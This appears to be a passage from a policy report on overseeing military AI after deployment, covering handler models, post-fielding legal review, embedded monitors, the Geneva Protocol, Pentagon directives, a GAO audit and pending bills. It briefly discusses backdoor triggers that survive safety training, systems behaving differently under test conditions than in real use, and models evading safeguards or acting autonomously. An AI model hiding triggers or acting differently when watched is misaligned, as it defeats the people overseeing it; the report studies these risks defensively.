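The US Army calls its mine-detection dogs tools, as Nichols points out, yet it assigns missions to dog teams and tracks their readiness. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) bases a full proposal on the comparison with military dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, and the dog sometimes disobeys, but the handler still relies on it after learning from long experience what it does well and what upsets it. People also trust one another without being able to inspect each other's thoughts, so Wood argues that trust in an opaque AI system can grow out of familiarity too.

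The handler works with the system throughout its life. During design, developers can include features that help a handler understand the outputs. During training, the handler learns what data the system is learning from, watches its mistakes and how the trainers correct them, and tries to trick or break it. In the field, an officer orders the handler to use the system for a task, and the handler judges whether using it there would be lawful and safe. A handler who thinks a strike would put civilians at too much risk must halt it. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining. The handler is responsible for what the system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for the decision to take off the dog's muzzle.

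Training is the most useful stage for a handler to take part in and the hardest to arrange. A soldier who has spent weeks trying to fool a target-recognition model will know things about it that no manual contains. But suppliers train commercial language models before the military buys them, so a handler could usually join only later tuning or testing on the unit's own data. The proposal therefore suits a drone built for the armed forces much better than a general chatbot. It also assumes roughly one handler per system, which isn't feasible for hundreds of thousands of office agents.

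Wood lists several ways the comparison with dogs fails. A dog's mistake usually has a local cause, such as fear, while an AI system's mistake may come from bad training data or enemy interference, and networked copies can repeat it across many vehicles at once. The handler therefore has to watch for different warning signs. Dogs can also show sincerity, but it is unclear how an AI system could. Soldiers who regard its friendly signals as just programming may trust it less.

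Attachment causes the opposite problem. Wood cites a press report, more than 15 years old, about a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a wrecked robot with tears in his eyes and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. One remedy Wood suggests is to let the handler bond with the software and load it into whichever vehicle is going out, so that losing the vehicle doesn't mean losing the partner. This might stop soldiers from risking their lives for a machine, but the handler would still be attached to the software, which a monitor may have to declare unfit for use.

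Updates weaken the analogy further, because a dog is the same dog after a week in the kennel, while a handler's feel for a model that was updated overnight is based on the old version. Wood concedes that even pet owners, who are good at sensing when something is wrong, are not always good at predicting what the animal will do, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

Of the people in these proposals, the handler has the clearest personal duty to stop an attack. But Wood only sketches the proposal and leaves the institutional problems to later work. An officer who wants the strike could presumably assign it to a more willing handler. The handler also has a conflict of interest after an accident, because he or she answers for the harm and helps to diagnose the cause. The handler would benefit from a finding that the software was to blame or that nobody could have foreseen the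 fault.

### Review that continues after fielding

In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025), a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, starts from faults that nobody could have found in testing and illustrates them with two invented cases. In one, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern in the local clothing, seen from a certain angle, causes the software to misidentify them. In the other, officers under pressure consult a chat-based system about targets and phrase their requests urgently, which leads the model to favor speed over accuracy. After a month, a report by a non-governmental organization reveals that many of the targets they approved were civilians.

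In both cases, people's knowledge of the system changed, but the software didn't. Most rules that require a new legal review apply when someone modifies a weapon or uses it in a new setting, so they would not have applied here. Kwik therefore wants reviewers to treat every approval as provisional, keep collecting data after fielding instead of waiting for complaints, and revise the approval as soon as the data warrant it. They could withdraw approval for the targeting system, or ban the drones from regions where people wear that clothing.

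Such a review would probably take longer than the month in which the civilians died, so commanders would also have to watch for errors themselves. They would track harm to civilians after each attack and share reports with neighboring units and their superiors. To see why sharing matters, suppose ordinary causes produce an average of one misidentification per platoon every ten months. A platoon then has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one in any month, and its commander could reasonably put it down to bad luck. Ten platoons together would expect one that month. If they report six, the chance of ordinary causes producing at least that many is about 1 in 1,700.

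Kwik accepts three responses from a platoon commander who sees such a pattern. The commander may ground the drones, fly them only after surveillance has found no local civilians nearby, or keep them for defense where no civilians are present. Kwik rejects a fourth response, flying them whenever nobody in sight is wearing distinctive clothing, because the reports show only that the errors involve local civilians, and it is still a guess that their clothing is the cause. In the targeting case, the officers should suspend the system at once, because they don't know what is wrong with it.

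Under this plan, the commander and the reviewers would work from the same records, and either could stop a system. The reviewers could restrict the drones even if the commander thought they were safe. The plan would require considerable resources. Kwik acknowledges that tracking civilian harm after every attack could take surveillance aircraft and staff away from other work, and that states would need people and communications to handle the reports.

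He also assumes that everyone acts in good faith, but his legal reasoning implies that a cynical commander has a reason not to ask about risks, because a court can't find the criminal intent needed to convict a commander who did not know about them. Even honest commanders may not look closely. In his account of the two cases, platoon commanders dismiss the errors as isolated accidents, and the officers using the targeting system are too busy planning the next attack to check the last one. An outside reviewer who depends on such commanders for data will get it late.

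CSET's cycle of repeated certification could fill part of this gap, because it examines the unit along with the software. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass examinations for their role, and commanders would set the time, place and circumstances in which the unit may use the system. A unit could therefore lose its certification even if the software had not degraded, for example because its trained operators had left. But because certification happens at intervals, a fault that appears the week after an inspection may last until the next one unless somebody in the unit is monitoring the system.

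### An officer who reports elsewhere

CSET recommends a responsible AI officer, a role close to that of an independent monitor. The officer would work in the unit and report incidents to a higher authority. They would also teach colleagues about AI, pass on new information and document users' mistakes and software flaws.

Reporting to a higher authority does not by itself make the officer independent. If the commander writes the officer's evaluation and clears every report, the higher authority will learn little that the commander doesn't want it to know. In a stronger version of the proposal, an outside office would choose, evaluate and reassign the officer, who would have direct access to the logs and the operators. The officer would take each problem to the commander first. If the commander agreed, the unit would correct or suspend the tool and the outside office would receive a copy of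 the report. If the commander disagreed, the tool would stay in use, but the commander would have to explain why in writing, and the outside office would receive both opinions. The officer might also have authority to suspend tools the unit doesn't need for the current fight, such as an agent that drafts reports.

The commander would still be responsible for what the unit did, while the monitor would be responsible for failing to look or report. Whoever does the monitoring needs software that keeps usable records, and a unit can't easily add that feature later. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the military to set standards for "monitorability" when it buys a system.

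The main objection to outside monitors is that they would split command. National Review's *More Political Interference Will Hurt, Not Help, the U.S. Military* (2022), an opinion piece, opposed a plan to place civilian-harm staff with military units. It argued that soldiers have to carry out orders immediately, that commanders have to bear responsibility for the result, and that outside arbiters violate unity of command, the principle that each force has a single commander. The piece was not about AI, but its argument also applies to AI monitors. On AI in particular, *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, identifies passive oversight and diffuse responsibility as the most dangerous conditions. A second person watching the system could make this worse if the commander assumed that the monitor was checking it and the monitor assumed that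 the commander would act.

The objection that an independent monitor divides command is much stronger against a monitor who can stop a system than against one who can only report. Someone who reads logs and writes to headquarters gives no orders, so the unit still has one commander. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* holds that human command at every level must keep the ability to monitor, intervene in and terminate a system's actions. A monitor who only reports leaves that ability with the commander and gives the commander better grounds for using it. Reporting can still affect decisions indirectly, since a commander who expects headquarters to second-guess every choice may hesitate. The record of military lawyers and civilian-harm staff is better evidence of how much this happens than any argument about AI.

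Some writers also object that monitoring takes time. An extreme version of this objection, in Small Wars Journal, concerns future wars between forces with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. In such a war, the side that slows down to let humans intervene is shattered immediately. This is speculation about machines that no army has fielded. Even if it were right, it would count against approving each action beforehand, not against examining the records later. A monitor who finds on Tuesday that Monday's target list contained errors has not delayed Monday's attacks. Stopping the system on Tuesday does have a downside, and that decision can stay with the commander.

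### Being told things and reporting them

It is easier to give a monitor authority than to get people to cooperate with them. A monitor needs the commander's trust to hear about problems that the logs don't show, but also needs some independence from the commander to report those problems. Increasing either often reduces the other.

Whether the commander or a separate office should appoint a unit's monitor depends on whose interests count. In an invented example, a unit's AI tools develop 100 faults in a year. A monitor whom the commander appoints and evaluates hears about 80 of them, gets 50 corrected by talking to people, and reports 10 outside the unit. A monitor from a separate office hears about 30, gets 15 corrected, and reports 27 outside the unit. The unit is better off with the commander's monitor, because more of its faults are corrected. If 50 other units use the same software,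 they are better off with the outside monitor, who warns them of 27 faults instead of 10. Outside reporting is therefore more valuable for faults in shared software than for faults in one officer's habits.

The unit's own monitor may stay silent about an error without being dishonest. Someone who works long nights with the staff will tend to believe them when they say an error was a one-off, much as the platoon commanders do in Kwik's drone case. The monitor also knows that a report may bring inspectors to the unit and cause it to lose a tool that everyone likes. If the commander also writes the monitor's evaluation, staying silent is easier than reporting.

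A monitor with direct access to the logs can find recorded faults without waiting for someone to mention them. The monitor still needs the unit's trust to learn about things the logs don't record, such as a tool that a section adopted without permission, or a habit of approving targets in batches at the end of a shift. People will talk about these more freely if they know what the monitor will do with the information. One workable rule would be to report every software fault automatically to an office outside the unit, without naming the operator, and to raise careless use with the commander first. The outside office would hear about careless use only if it continued or if someone came to harm.

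This rule won't cover every case. In Kwik's targeting case, the model responded dangerously to the officers' urgent wording, so a report on the software would also reveal how the officers had been working. After civilian deaths, nobody could honestly promise them anonymity. The monitor should explain this exception on the first day, because operators who discover it after an accident won't confide in the next monitor.

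### Deceived, pressured or corrupted monitors

The AI system can mislead a monitor without anyone intending it. In the targeting case, a monitor who tried to reproduce the errors with calm, carefully worded questions would get accurate answers and conclude that the system was fine. Kwik notes that testers who know they are in a simulation may write differently from officers in a real operation. The monitor therefore has to replay the officers' actual requests, including their hurried wording.

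Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data. Soldiers could easily mistake this for loyalty, and a monitor who has come to like the machine may accept that explanation and never look for the real one. Wood warns of a similar risk with the system's own explanations, which can give handlers a false sense of security and dull their instincts.

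Someone may also have planted a hidden trigger in the model. In Anthropic experiments that Nichols cites, hidden behavior of this kind survived later safety training. Nichols proposes probing the model's internal activity for signs of a trigger, retraining every copy if one has a trigger, and using foreign models only where a single failure would be survivable. A unit can do the probing only if it has the model's weights, and a monitor without technical training would have to rely on someone else to interpret the results.

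Pressure on the monitor will more often come from the monitor's own side than from the enemy. During an offensive, a commander can apply pressure without threats, just by asking in front of the staff whether the monitor really wants to take away the targeting tool tonight. An evaluation written elsewhere helps the monitor a little in resisting this pressure. So does a threshold set in advance, such as suspending the tool if more than 10% of the week's checked outputs are wrong, because the monitor can then point to a number that the commander accepted in a quieter week.

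Guarding against bribery and collusion requires records that the monitor can't edit. Automatic logs help, and Kwik cites an argument that they leave less room for collusion in investigations. The outside office should receive its copy directly, since a log that passes through a corrupt monitor offers no protection. It could then recheck a random sample of the cases the monitor cleared. If a monitor concealed 20 faults in a year and the office rechecked 10% of the cleared cases, it would have an 88% chance of picking at least one. The monitor, unlike the AI system, has a career to lose, so the prospect of these checks may prevent most of the concealment.

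## What law and military rules require, and what auditors found

Commanders already have some of the duties these proposals describe, because the law of armed conflict makes them responsible for checking targets and for what their subordinates do. Rules specific to military AI concentrate on design, testing and approval, and contain much less about the period after a unit starts using a system.

### The law of armed conflict

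Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, adds to the protection that the Geneva Conventions give civilians in wars between states. It contains no duty to monitor a machine's performance, but what it requires of people after a system is fielded depends largely on what they know or could find out.

Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose means and methods that avoid harm to civilians as far as feasible. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations.

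Most of these duties apply to one attack at a time, while a monitor reviews months of attacks. Past results still matter because they are evidence about the next target. If a unit attacks ten vehicles a week based on a tool's labels, it should expect to hit one wrong vehicle every two weeks at a 5% error rate, and three every two weeks at 15%. If a commander knows about the higher rate and could send a drone for a second look but doesn't, the commander has probably not done everything feasible.

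A commander who doesn't know the rate because nobody keeps a tally is harder to judge. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, and that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them. A narrow reading excuses the commander, while a wider one makes keeping a tally part of constant care. The wider reading seems better for a tool that a unit uses every day and whose logs it already holds. But the treaty doesn't settle the question, and in war it is often much harder to learn what a strike hit than to read a log.

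Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary and at the appropriate level. These advisers are the treaty's nearest equivalent to embedded monitors, since they are specialists who advise commanders but give no orders. Their expertise is in law, however, so an adviser reviewing a strike can find out how reliable the tool's labels have been only if someone else has measured it.

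Articles 86 and 87 require commanders to prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol by their subordinates, suppress them where necessary and report them to the competent authorities. A superior who did not take all feasible measures to stop a subordinate's breach can face penal or disciplinary responsibility if he or she knew of it or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen.

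Both articles concern breaches by people, so a mislabeled truck is not a breach by itself. But an operator who approves targets without the checks that Article 57 requires may commit one. A monitor's written warning then has legal weight, because a commander who has read that operators are accepting the tool's labels without checking them will find it much harder to plead ignorance. This gives a monitor some leverage even without stop authority. The same rule also gives a nervous commander a reason to prefer that the monitor put nothing in writing.

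The treaty requires weapons reviews only in Article 36, which applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A heavily retrained targeting model might count as new, but the article sets no threshold for how much change makes a weapon new and no date for a repeat review.

The Protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, Ukraine, Russia and China. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties either. Many of its rules still bind these countries as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as legally required. The core of Article 57 is widely considered one of those rules. The United States accepts duties to take feasible precautions and to hold commanders responsible, but not every detail of the Protocol's wording.

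The Pentagon's directive on its law-of-war program also requires personnel to report incidents that may involve a violation of the law of war. It would not require them to report a tool that wastes a battery's ammunition on empty trucks, or a rising error rate if a careful analyst had so far caught the errors.

### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 binds the whole department, and its latest version appears to be from January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. A program that only recommends targets to an analyst is not a weapon. Maven and the agents on GenAI.mil therefore fall largely outside the directive, even when their output contributes to a strike.

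For weapons that it does cover, the strictest requirements apply before fielding. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives this review for urgent military need. Human-supervised defensive weapons like the Phalanx gun don't need the senior review, but they still need testing and a legal review.

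Some duties continue after fielding. If the system changes, the service that owns it must test it again to confirm that its safety features still work. This includes regression tests, which check that a software change has not broken something that used to work. New testing is also required if machine learning changes how the weapon operates. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, mission, intended surroundings, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. The services must also periodically review training and tactics, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and can't do.

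These triggers cover more than new software. If an enemy adopts camouflage that fools a weapon's target recognition, the expected countermeasures have changed and the approval may no longer hold. Units learn of such a change from the weapon's results in the field, but the directive does not put anyone in the unit in charge of collecting those results. Commanders must use the weapon as its designers and testers intended. The department's AI office is responsible for monitoring and evaluating AI in these weapons and advising the secretary, but it works from headquarters and needs the units to send it data.

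The directive also requires autonomous weapons to do some monitoring themselves. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or seek further input from the operator. Its controls must show operators the system's state and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These features can stop a weapon that leaves its area, but they don't help if it stays inside the area and keeps misidentifying trucks.

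### The American tenets and toolkit

The Pentagon's principles for AI apply far more widely than its weapons directive. In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles, one of which requires the department to be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. In May 2021 the deputy secretary added six "Responsible AI" tenets, which cover governance, trust among the people who use AI in combat, the product life cycle, requirements, cooperation with outsiders including allies, and the workforce.

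The tenet on trust calls for a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback. It does not require any particular officer to do the monitoring, and it does not specify any event that triggers a new review. The tenets are only a memo. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department had signaled that the tenets should be implemented but had not made them an instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

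Weapons are a partial exception, because Directive 3000.09 requires their AI to be consistent with the ethical principles and the department's plan for carrying out the tenets. A fault-prone drone is therefore subject to a firmer rule than a fault-prone planning tool, even though the planning tool may influence many more decisions.

That plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022, divided the work into 64 lines of effort. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the central AI office is to issue guidance, and the department's components (the military services, agencies and commands) are to carry out the work. The components must find the money and the people themselves. One of the first steps they finished was designating or hiring officials to lead Responsible AI work.

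The AI office published a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 to help project teams apply the principles. Its central assessment, SHIELD, is named for six activities, and the last two are logging for traceability and detecting problems through continuous monitoring. A team that follows it records its decisions and known risks, tracks the system and its surroundings after deployment, and returns to earlier steps when something changes. The toolkit is the most practical American text on monitoring, but it is voluntary. It also depends on a project team that still exists after the system has gone to a unit, and an agent that a staff officer built in an afternoon may not have one.

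The Marine Corps told GAO in a survey that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an anonymous blog's summary of the audit. Much of the work on targets and intelligence happens on classified networks.

### JSP 936 in Britain

Britain has put more of its requirements into one text that its defense staff must follow. This is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence policy from November 2024. Its first part is a directive, and it covers AI across the ministry, from weapons to office software. It is not a statute, and it binds a company only as far as the company's contract repeats it.

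Each of the ministry's main organizations must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer who makes sure its AI projects follow the policy. Project teams must assess ethical risk, refer riskier projects to more senior people and continue assurance while the system is in service. They must reassess the risks when the system, its purpose or its operating environment changes significantly. As a party to the Protocol, Britain must also carry out the legal reviews that Article 36 requires.

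Naming a senior officer is an advantage over the American memo, because a minister or an investigator knows whom to ask when monitoring has not happened. But the officer answers for a whole service or large organization rather than serving as an embedded monitor, and will normally learn about a fault in a brigade's targeting tool only if the brigade reports it. The policy requires monitoring of the system's performance, but the project team and the unit do this daily, under the same pressures as any operator or commander.

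The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the senior officers' own account of the first year. It is useful for showing what they are responsible for, but because they wrote it themselves, it is weaker evidence of compliance than an outside audit.

### The GAO survey

GAO's review is the best outside evidence on whether actual projects apply the American rules. Its auditors worked from September 2024 to October 2026 and surveyed ten components about one AI "use case" each, a specific scenario in which the component uses AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the ten were the department's five military services, the commands for special operations and cyber warfare, and three agencies that deal respectively with military intelligence, maps and satellite imagery, and weapons of mass destruction. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

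The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, and four said they had not. Seven said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Four said none of the requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets.

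The three who did not know are the most striking result for monitoring. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their officials may not have considered the question yet. Even then the answer is a bad sign, because it is hard to add usable record-keeping after a system is designed. The same answer from a project already in use would be much worse. The totals don't show which kind of project the three answers came from.

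The seven positive answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are predictions by people involved in building the systems. "Continuous monitoring" could mean a dashboard that nobody opens or a trained officer with the right to suspend the tool. To find out which, an auditor would have to visit units, ask for last month's error tally and check what anyone did about it.

The answers on risk are also hard to interpret, because an office that has identified operational risks may have a dangerous system or may just have looked harder than the others. The four offices that had identified none are not necessarily safer. The most worrying case would be officials who knew of risks but did not know about monitoring. The totals are consistent with anywhere from zero to three such officials.

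Oversight was more common on paper. Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities, perhaps because it is easier to create a body than to decide what it should do.

The Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, which limits how well a monitor can explain a fault it finds. Six of the ten components thought that sharing tools and lessons would help, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

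### What ten cases cannot show

GAO warned that its results do not generalize to the whole department. Its ten cases are less than 3% of the 378 AI use cases that officials counted in February 2026, and EconoTimes reports that officials thought the true number was probably higher.

If GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share between about 7% and 65% at 95% confidence, or 25 to 247 of the 378 projects. An auditor would need a random sample of roughly 67 projects to narrow the margin to about ten percentage points either way. GAO's sample was not random, so even the wide range is only an illustration. Components may have offered projects they were proud of, in which case the average project is worse, or early projects may have been overrepresented, in which case fielded ones do better.

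However the sample was chosen, it does show that the practice the tenets call for is not universal. Among ten separate organizations, three officials couldn't confirm that anyone would monitor their system.

The survey's timing also limits what it can show. It closed four months before GenAI.mil opened, and before the January 2026 strategy required the department to become an "AI-first" force. GAO updated its case summaries with information up to March 2026, but the survey answers describe the summer of 2025. They don't show how units monitor the hundreds of thousands of agents that staff have built since. The figure of 378 counts scenarios, and one scenario could include many agents.

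### The office that was supposed to help

The department's main forum for these problems, the Responsible AI Working Council, was largely inactive when the survey took place. It had brought components together since 2021 but did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they ran into problems during this gap that would have benefited from collaboration. Joint Staff officials, for example, had trouble coordinating their share of the 2022 plan. The council has met since then, but it had no charter when GAO reported, so its members' duties and how often it should meet were undefined.

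A 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including an AI ethicist, for the Responsible AI Division, the part of the AI office that runs the program. Only three were filled as of February 2026, and officials said the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The 378 known use cases work out to 126 per person, compared with about 38 if all ten positions were filled. The division was never meant to monitor each system, but even answering questions from that many projects would be difficult. Oliverio (2026) reported the same staffing figure in the *Military Times* article *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. As of April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

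Officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers. These aims conflict when monitoring shows that a popular tool should be withdrawn, and the division's superiors are judged largely on adoption.

The office also has a new place in the hierarchy. Until August 2025 its head reported directly to the deputy secretary. Since then the office has answered to the under secretary for research and engineering, so the people writing guidance on AI risk now work for an official whose main job is developing technology. In an announcement carried by Soldier Systems (2026), the office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, says it is responsible for getting tools to troops "at speed and scale". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had argued that moving too slowly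 was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October. In an earlier review, GAO had also asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partially agreed. In 2024 it planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money, but a year later it had given GAO no further information. The department can hardly tell how many of its AI specialists could serve as monitors until it knows who they are.

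### Duties before Congress

Two proposals in Congress would turn parts of this advice into law. The House of Representatives included one in its defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy. According to MeriTalk, the proposal would create a program to identify, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, from development and testing through operation. The program would therefore cover incidents in military units as well as at suppliers.

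Such a program would create a regular channel for reporting faults that break no law, which the existing texts lack. Whether it would work depends on details such as who must file a report, whether the commander must clear it first, and whether a near miss counts. If only harm counts as an incident, the program will receive no report of the camouflage problem until a strike hits the wrong truck, even if analysts have been catching the same error for weeks.

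The second proposal, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, puts the duty on suppliers. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in October 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to further conditions. The secretary of defense would have 180 days after passage to issue the regulations.

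Suppliers would have to disclose who has access to a model's weights and training, what security measures protect it, and any suspected material incidents. They would also report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted autonomously without prompting or behaved in other worrying ways. At least every 90 days, each supplier would certify that its information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying conduct by the model.

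The company's seven days to report begin when it discovers that the problem is material. If it takes a month to reach that conclusion, it could report 37 days after the first sign of trouble and still be on time. An agent that makes five errors a day would have made 185 by then. Requiring a preliminary report within a fixed time of the first sign of trouble would leave less to the judgment of a company that has an interest in protecting its product.

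The bill would also miss problems that suppliers can't see. A company may know from its own tests that its model sometimes ignores an instruction, but not that a brigade's analysts have stopped opening the evidence behind the model's recommendations. The $100 million threshold leaves out small companies, whose tools may reach a unit with less testing. The House program could fill both gaps, since it would cover incidents during operation regardless of the contract's value. The Senate bill would warn a unit's monitor about problems the unit could never find alone, if the Pentagon passes on the supplier's report.

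Neither proposal had become law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its defense bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, with Democrats objecting to military action against Iran and to the level of spending. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defense budget to be settled together. That would tie the incident program to an unrelated spending dispute.

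Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Banks and Gillibrand could try to attach their proposal to the defense bill before then or reintroduce it afterwards. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracting.

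## The record of human monitors placed inside military units

Armed forces have little experience of monitoring AI systems from inside a unit, but they have often placed people alongside commanders to monitor other people. Soviet political commissars, military legal advisers and American civilian-harm staff all did this, though they had different powers and reported to different superiors.

| Monitor | What they watch | Whom they answer to | Power over a decision | Effect on command |
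|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet commissar under dual command | Loyalty of commander and troops | The party, through a separate political chain | Countersigns orders | Slower decisions, blurred responsibility |
| US legal adviser | Legality of plans and attacks | The commander, with a direct line to senior lawyers | Advises | Commander still decides, but ignoring advice is risky |
| US civilian-harm staff | Risk to civilians, reports of harm | The commander, with weak links to a Pentagon committee | Advises | Most commands wanted to keep them |

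### Political commissars

In 1918 the Bolsheviks had few trained officers, so they hired tens of thousands who had served the tsar. Because they did not trust these men, they attached a commissar to each commander and required both signatures on orders. Under rules that Leon Trotsky issued that April, the commissar's signature meant only that an order had a military purpose and was not treason. A commissar who thought an attack unwise had to let it go ahead and report the objection to the next higher military council. He could delay an order only if he had good grounds to suspect treason.

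On paper, the commissar had narrow authority to block orders and a broad right to report outside the unit. But a commander who needed the commissar's signature had to satisfy the commissar, who in a civil war could easily mistake a bad order for a disloyal one.

The army moved gradually to single command in the 1920s, as more commanders joined the party. Stalin restored the commissars in May 1937, when he began to purge the officer corps, and new rules made commissar and commander jointly responsible for the unit, including its readiness to fight. He dropped dual command in August 1940, after a costly war against Finland, and brought it back in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion. He ended it in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, with a decree that said keeping the commissars could hold back improvements in the command of troops. Political officers stayed on as the commander's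 deputies and kept their separate reporting line, but they no longer countersigned orders.

Historians mostly agree that dual command slowed decisions and blurred responsibility, but they find it much harder to say how many defeats it caused. Each change to the command system came during a crisis that also affected the army's performance, and Roger Reese, a historian of the Red Army, blames much of its weakness in 1941 on an expansion that outran the supply of trained officers. The timing suggests that Stalin thought dual command weakened the army, since he twice gave it up when he most needed the army to fight well.

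The worst example is from Crimea in May 1942. Lev Mekhlis, the army's chief political officer, represented the high command there and had been overruling the front's commander for months. When the Germans attacked, he complained to Moscow about the commander. Stalin replied that Mekhlis was acting like an outside observer who bore no responsibility for the front. The Soviets lost more than 150,000 men in under two weeks. Mekhlis had far more power than an ordinary commissar, but a monitor of any rank who can interfere with decisions without answering for the result creates the same problem.

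Political officers in the later Soviet system had a separate reporting line, but it did not make them independent. The political scientist Timothy Colton argued in *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979) that they usually cooperated with commanders instead of policing them, because they lived in the same units and had many of the same interests.

China's army still uses political commissars. From the regiment upward, one serves beside the commander at the same level, and smaller units have political instructors. The unit's party committee makes the major decisions together. The commander then handles military matters, while the commissar handles personnel, discipline and political work. In an emergency they can act first and report to the committee afterwards. Foreign analysts often argue that sharing command would slow Chinese units in a fast war, but China has not fought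 a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence either way. The party has also accused the system's own leaders of corruption, and in October 2025 it expelled one of them, Admiral Miao Hua, who had run the army's political work.

Commissars' main job was to monitor loyalty, and few had the training to judge an artillery plan. Their history is therefore useful evidence about how requiring a second signature on orders affects command, but it provides almost no evidence about how well an embedded monitor finds mistakes.

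### Legal advisers in targeting

Military lawyers come closer to monitoring for errors, because they look at the facts behind a planned attack. In US forces a lawyer typically works in the operations center and sees the intelligence on the target, the rules of engagement, the proposed weapon and the estimate of harm to civilians. The lawyer can question any of these but usually has no independent way to check the intelligence. If analysts have wrongly identified a building as a barracks, the lawyer may correctly advise that a barracks is a lawful target without catching the mistake.

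American military lawyers advise commanders, who decide whether to attack. A commander can order an attack that a lawyer has called unlawful, but the advice would then be strong evidence against the commander in any investigation. This gives lawyers considerable influence even though they cannot stop an attack. Israel's military treats its chief lawyer's rulings on what the law requires as binding on commanders, although commanders still decide whether to carry out a lawful attack.

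US law also gives these lawyers some independence. It bars Defense Department officials from interfering with the legal advice that military lawyers give commanders. In matters of military justice, a command's senior lawyer may contact the senior lawyer of a higher command or the head of the service's legal corps directly. A commander can reject a lawyer's advice but can't lawfully stop the lawyer from consulting those superiors on such matters.

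The legal scholar Laura Dickinson interviewed US military lawyers about their work in Iraq and Afghanistan for *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010). She found that the lawyers had more influence when they worked closely with the troops and were committed to the rules, but also had an independent hierarchy behind them. The commander's support also mattered, because soldiers took the lawyer seriously when the commander did. Craig Jones, a geographer who interviewed lawyers involved in targeting for *The War Lawyers* (2020), put more weight on how legal advice enables attacks. A lawyer who says a strike is lawful makes it easier to approve, and lawyers often help planners find a version that can be approved.

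Both books depend heavily on what lawyers told the researchers, and lawyers have reason to remember the occasions when commanders listened. Finding out how often commanders listen would require a record of every piece of advice, the commander's decision and what the strike hit, and no public dataset contains this. The interviews are better evidence of the conditions in which lawyers felt able to speak.

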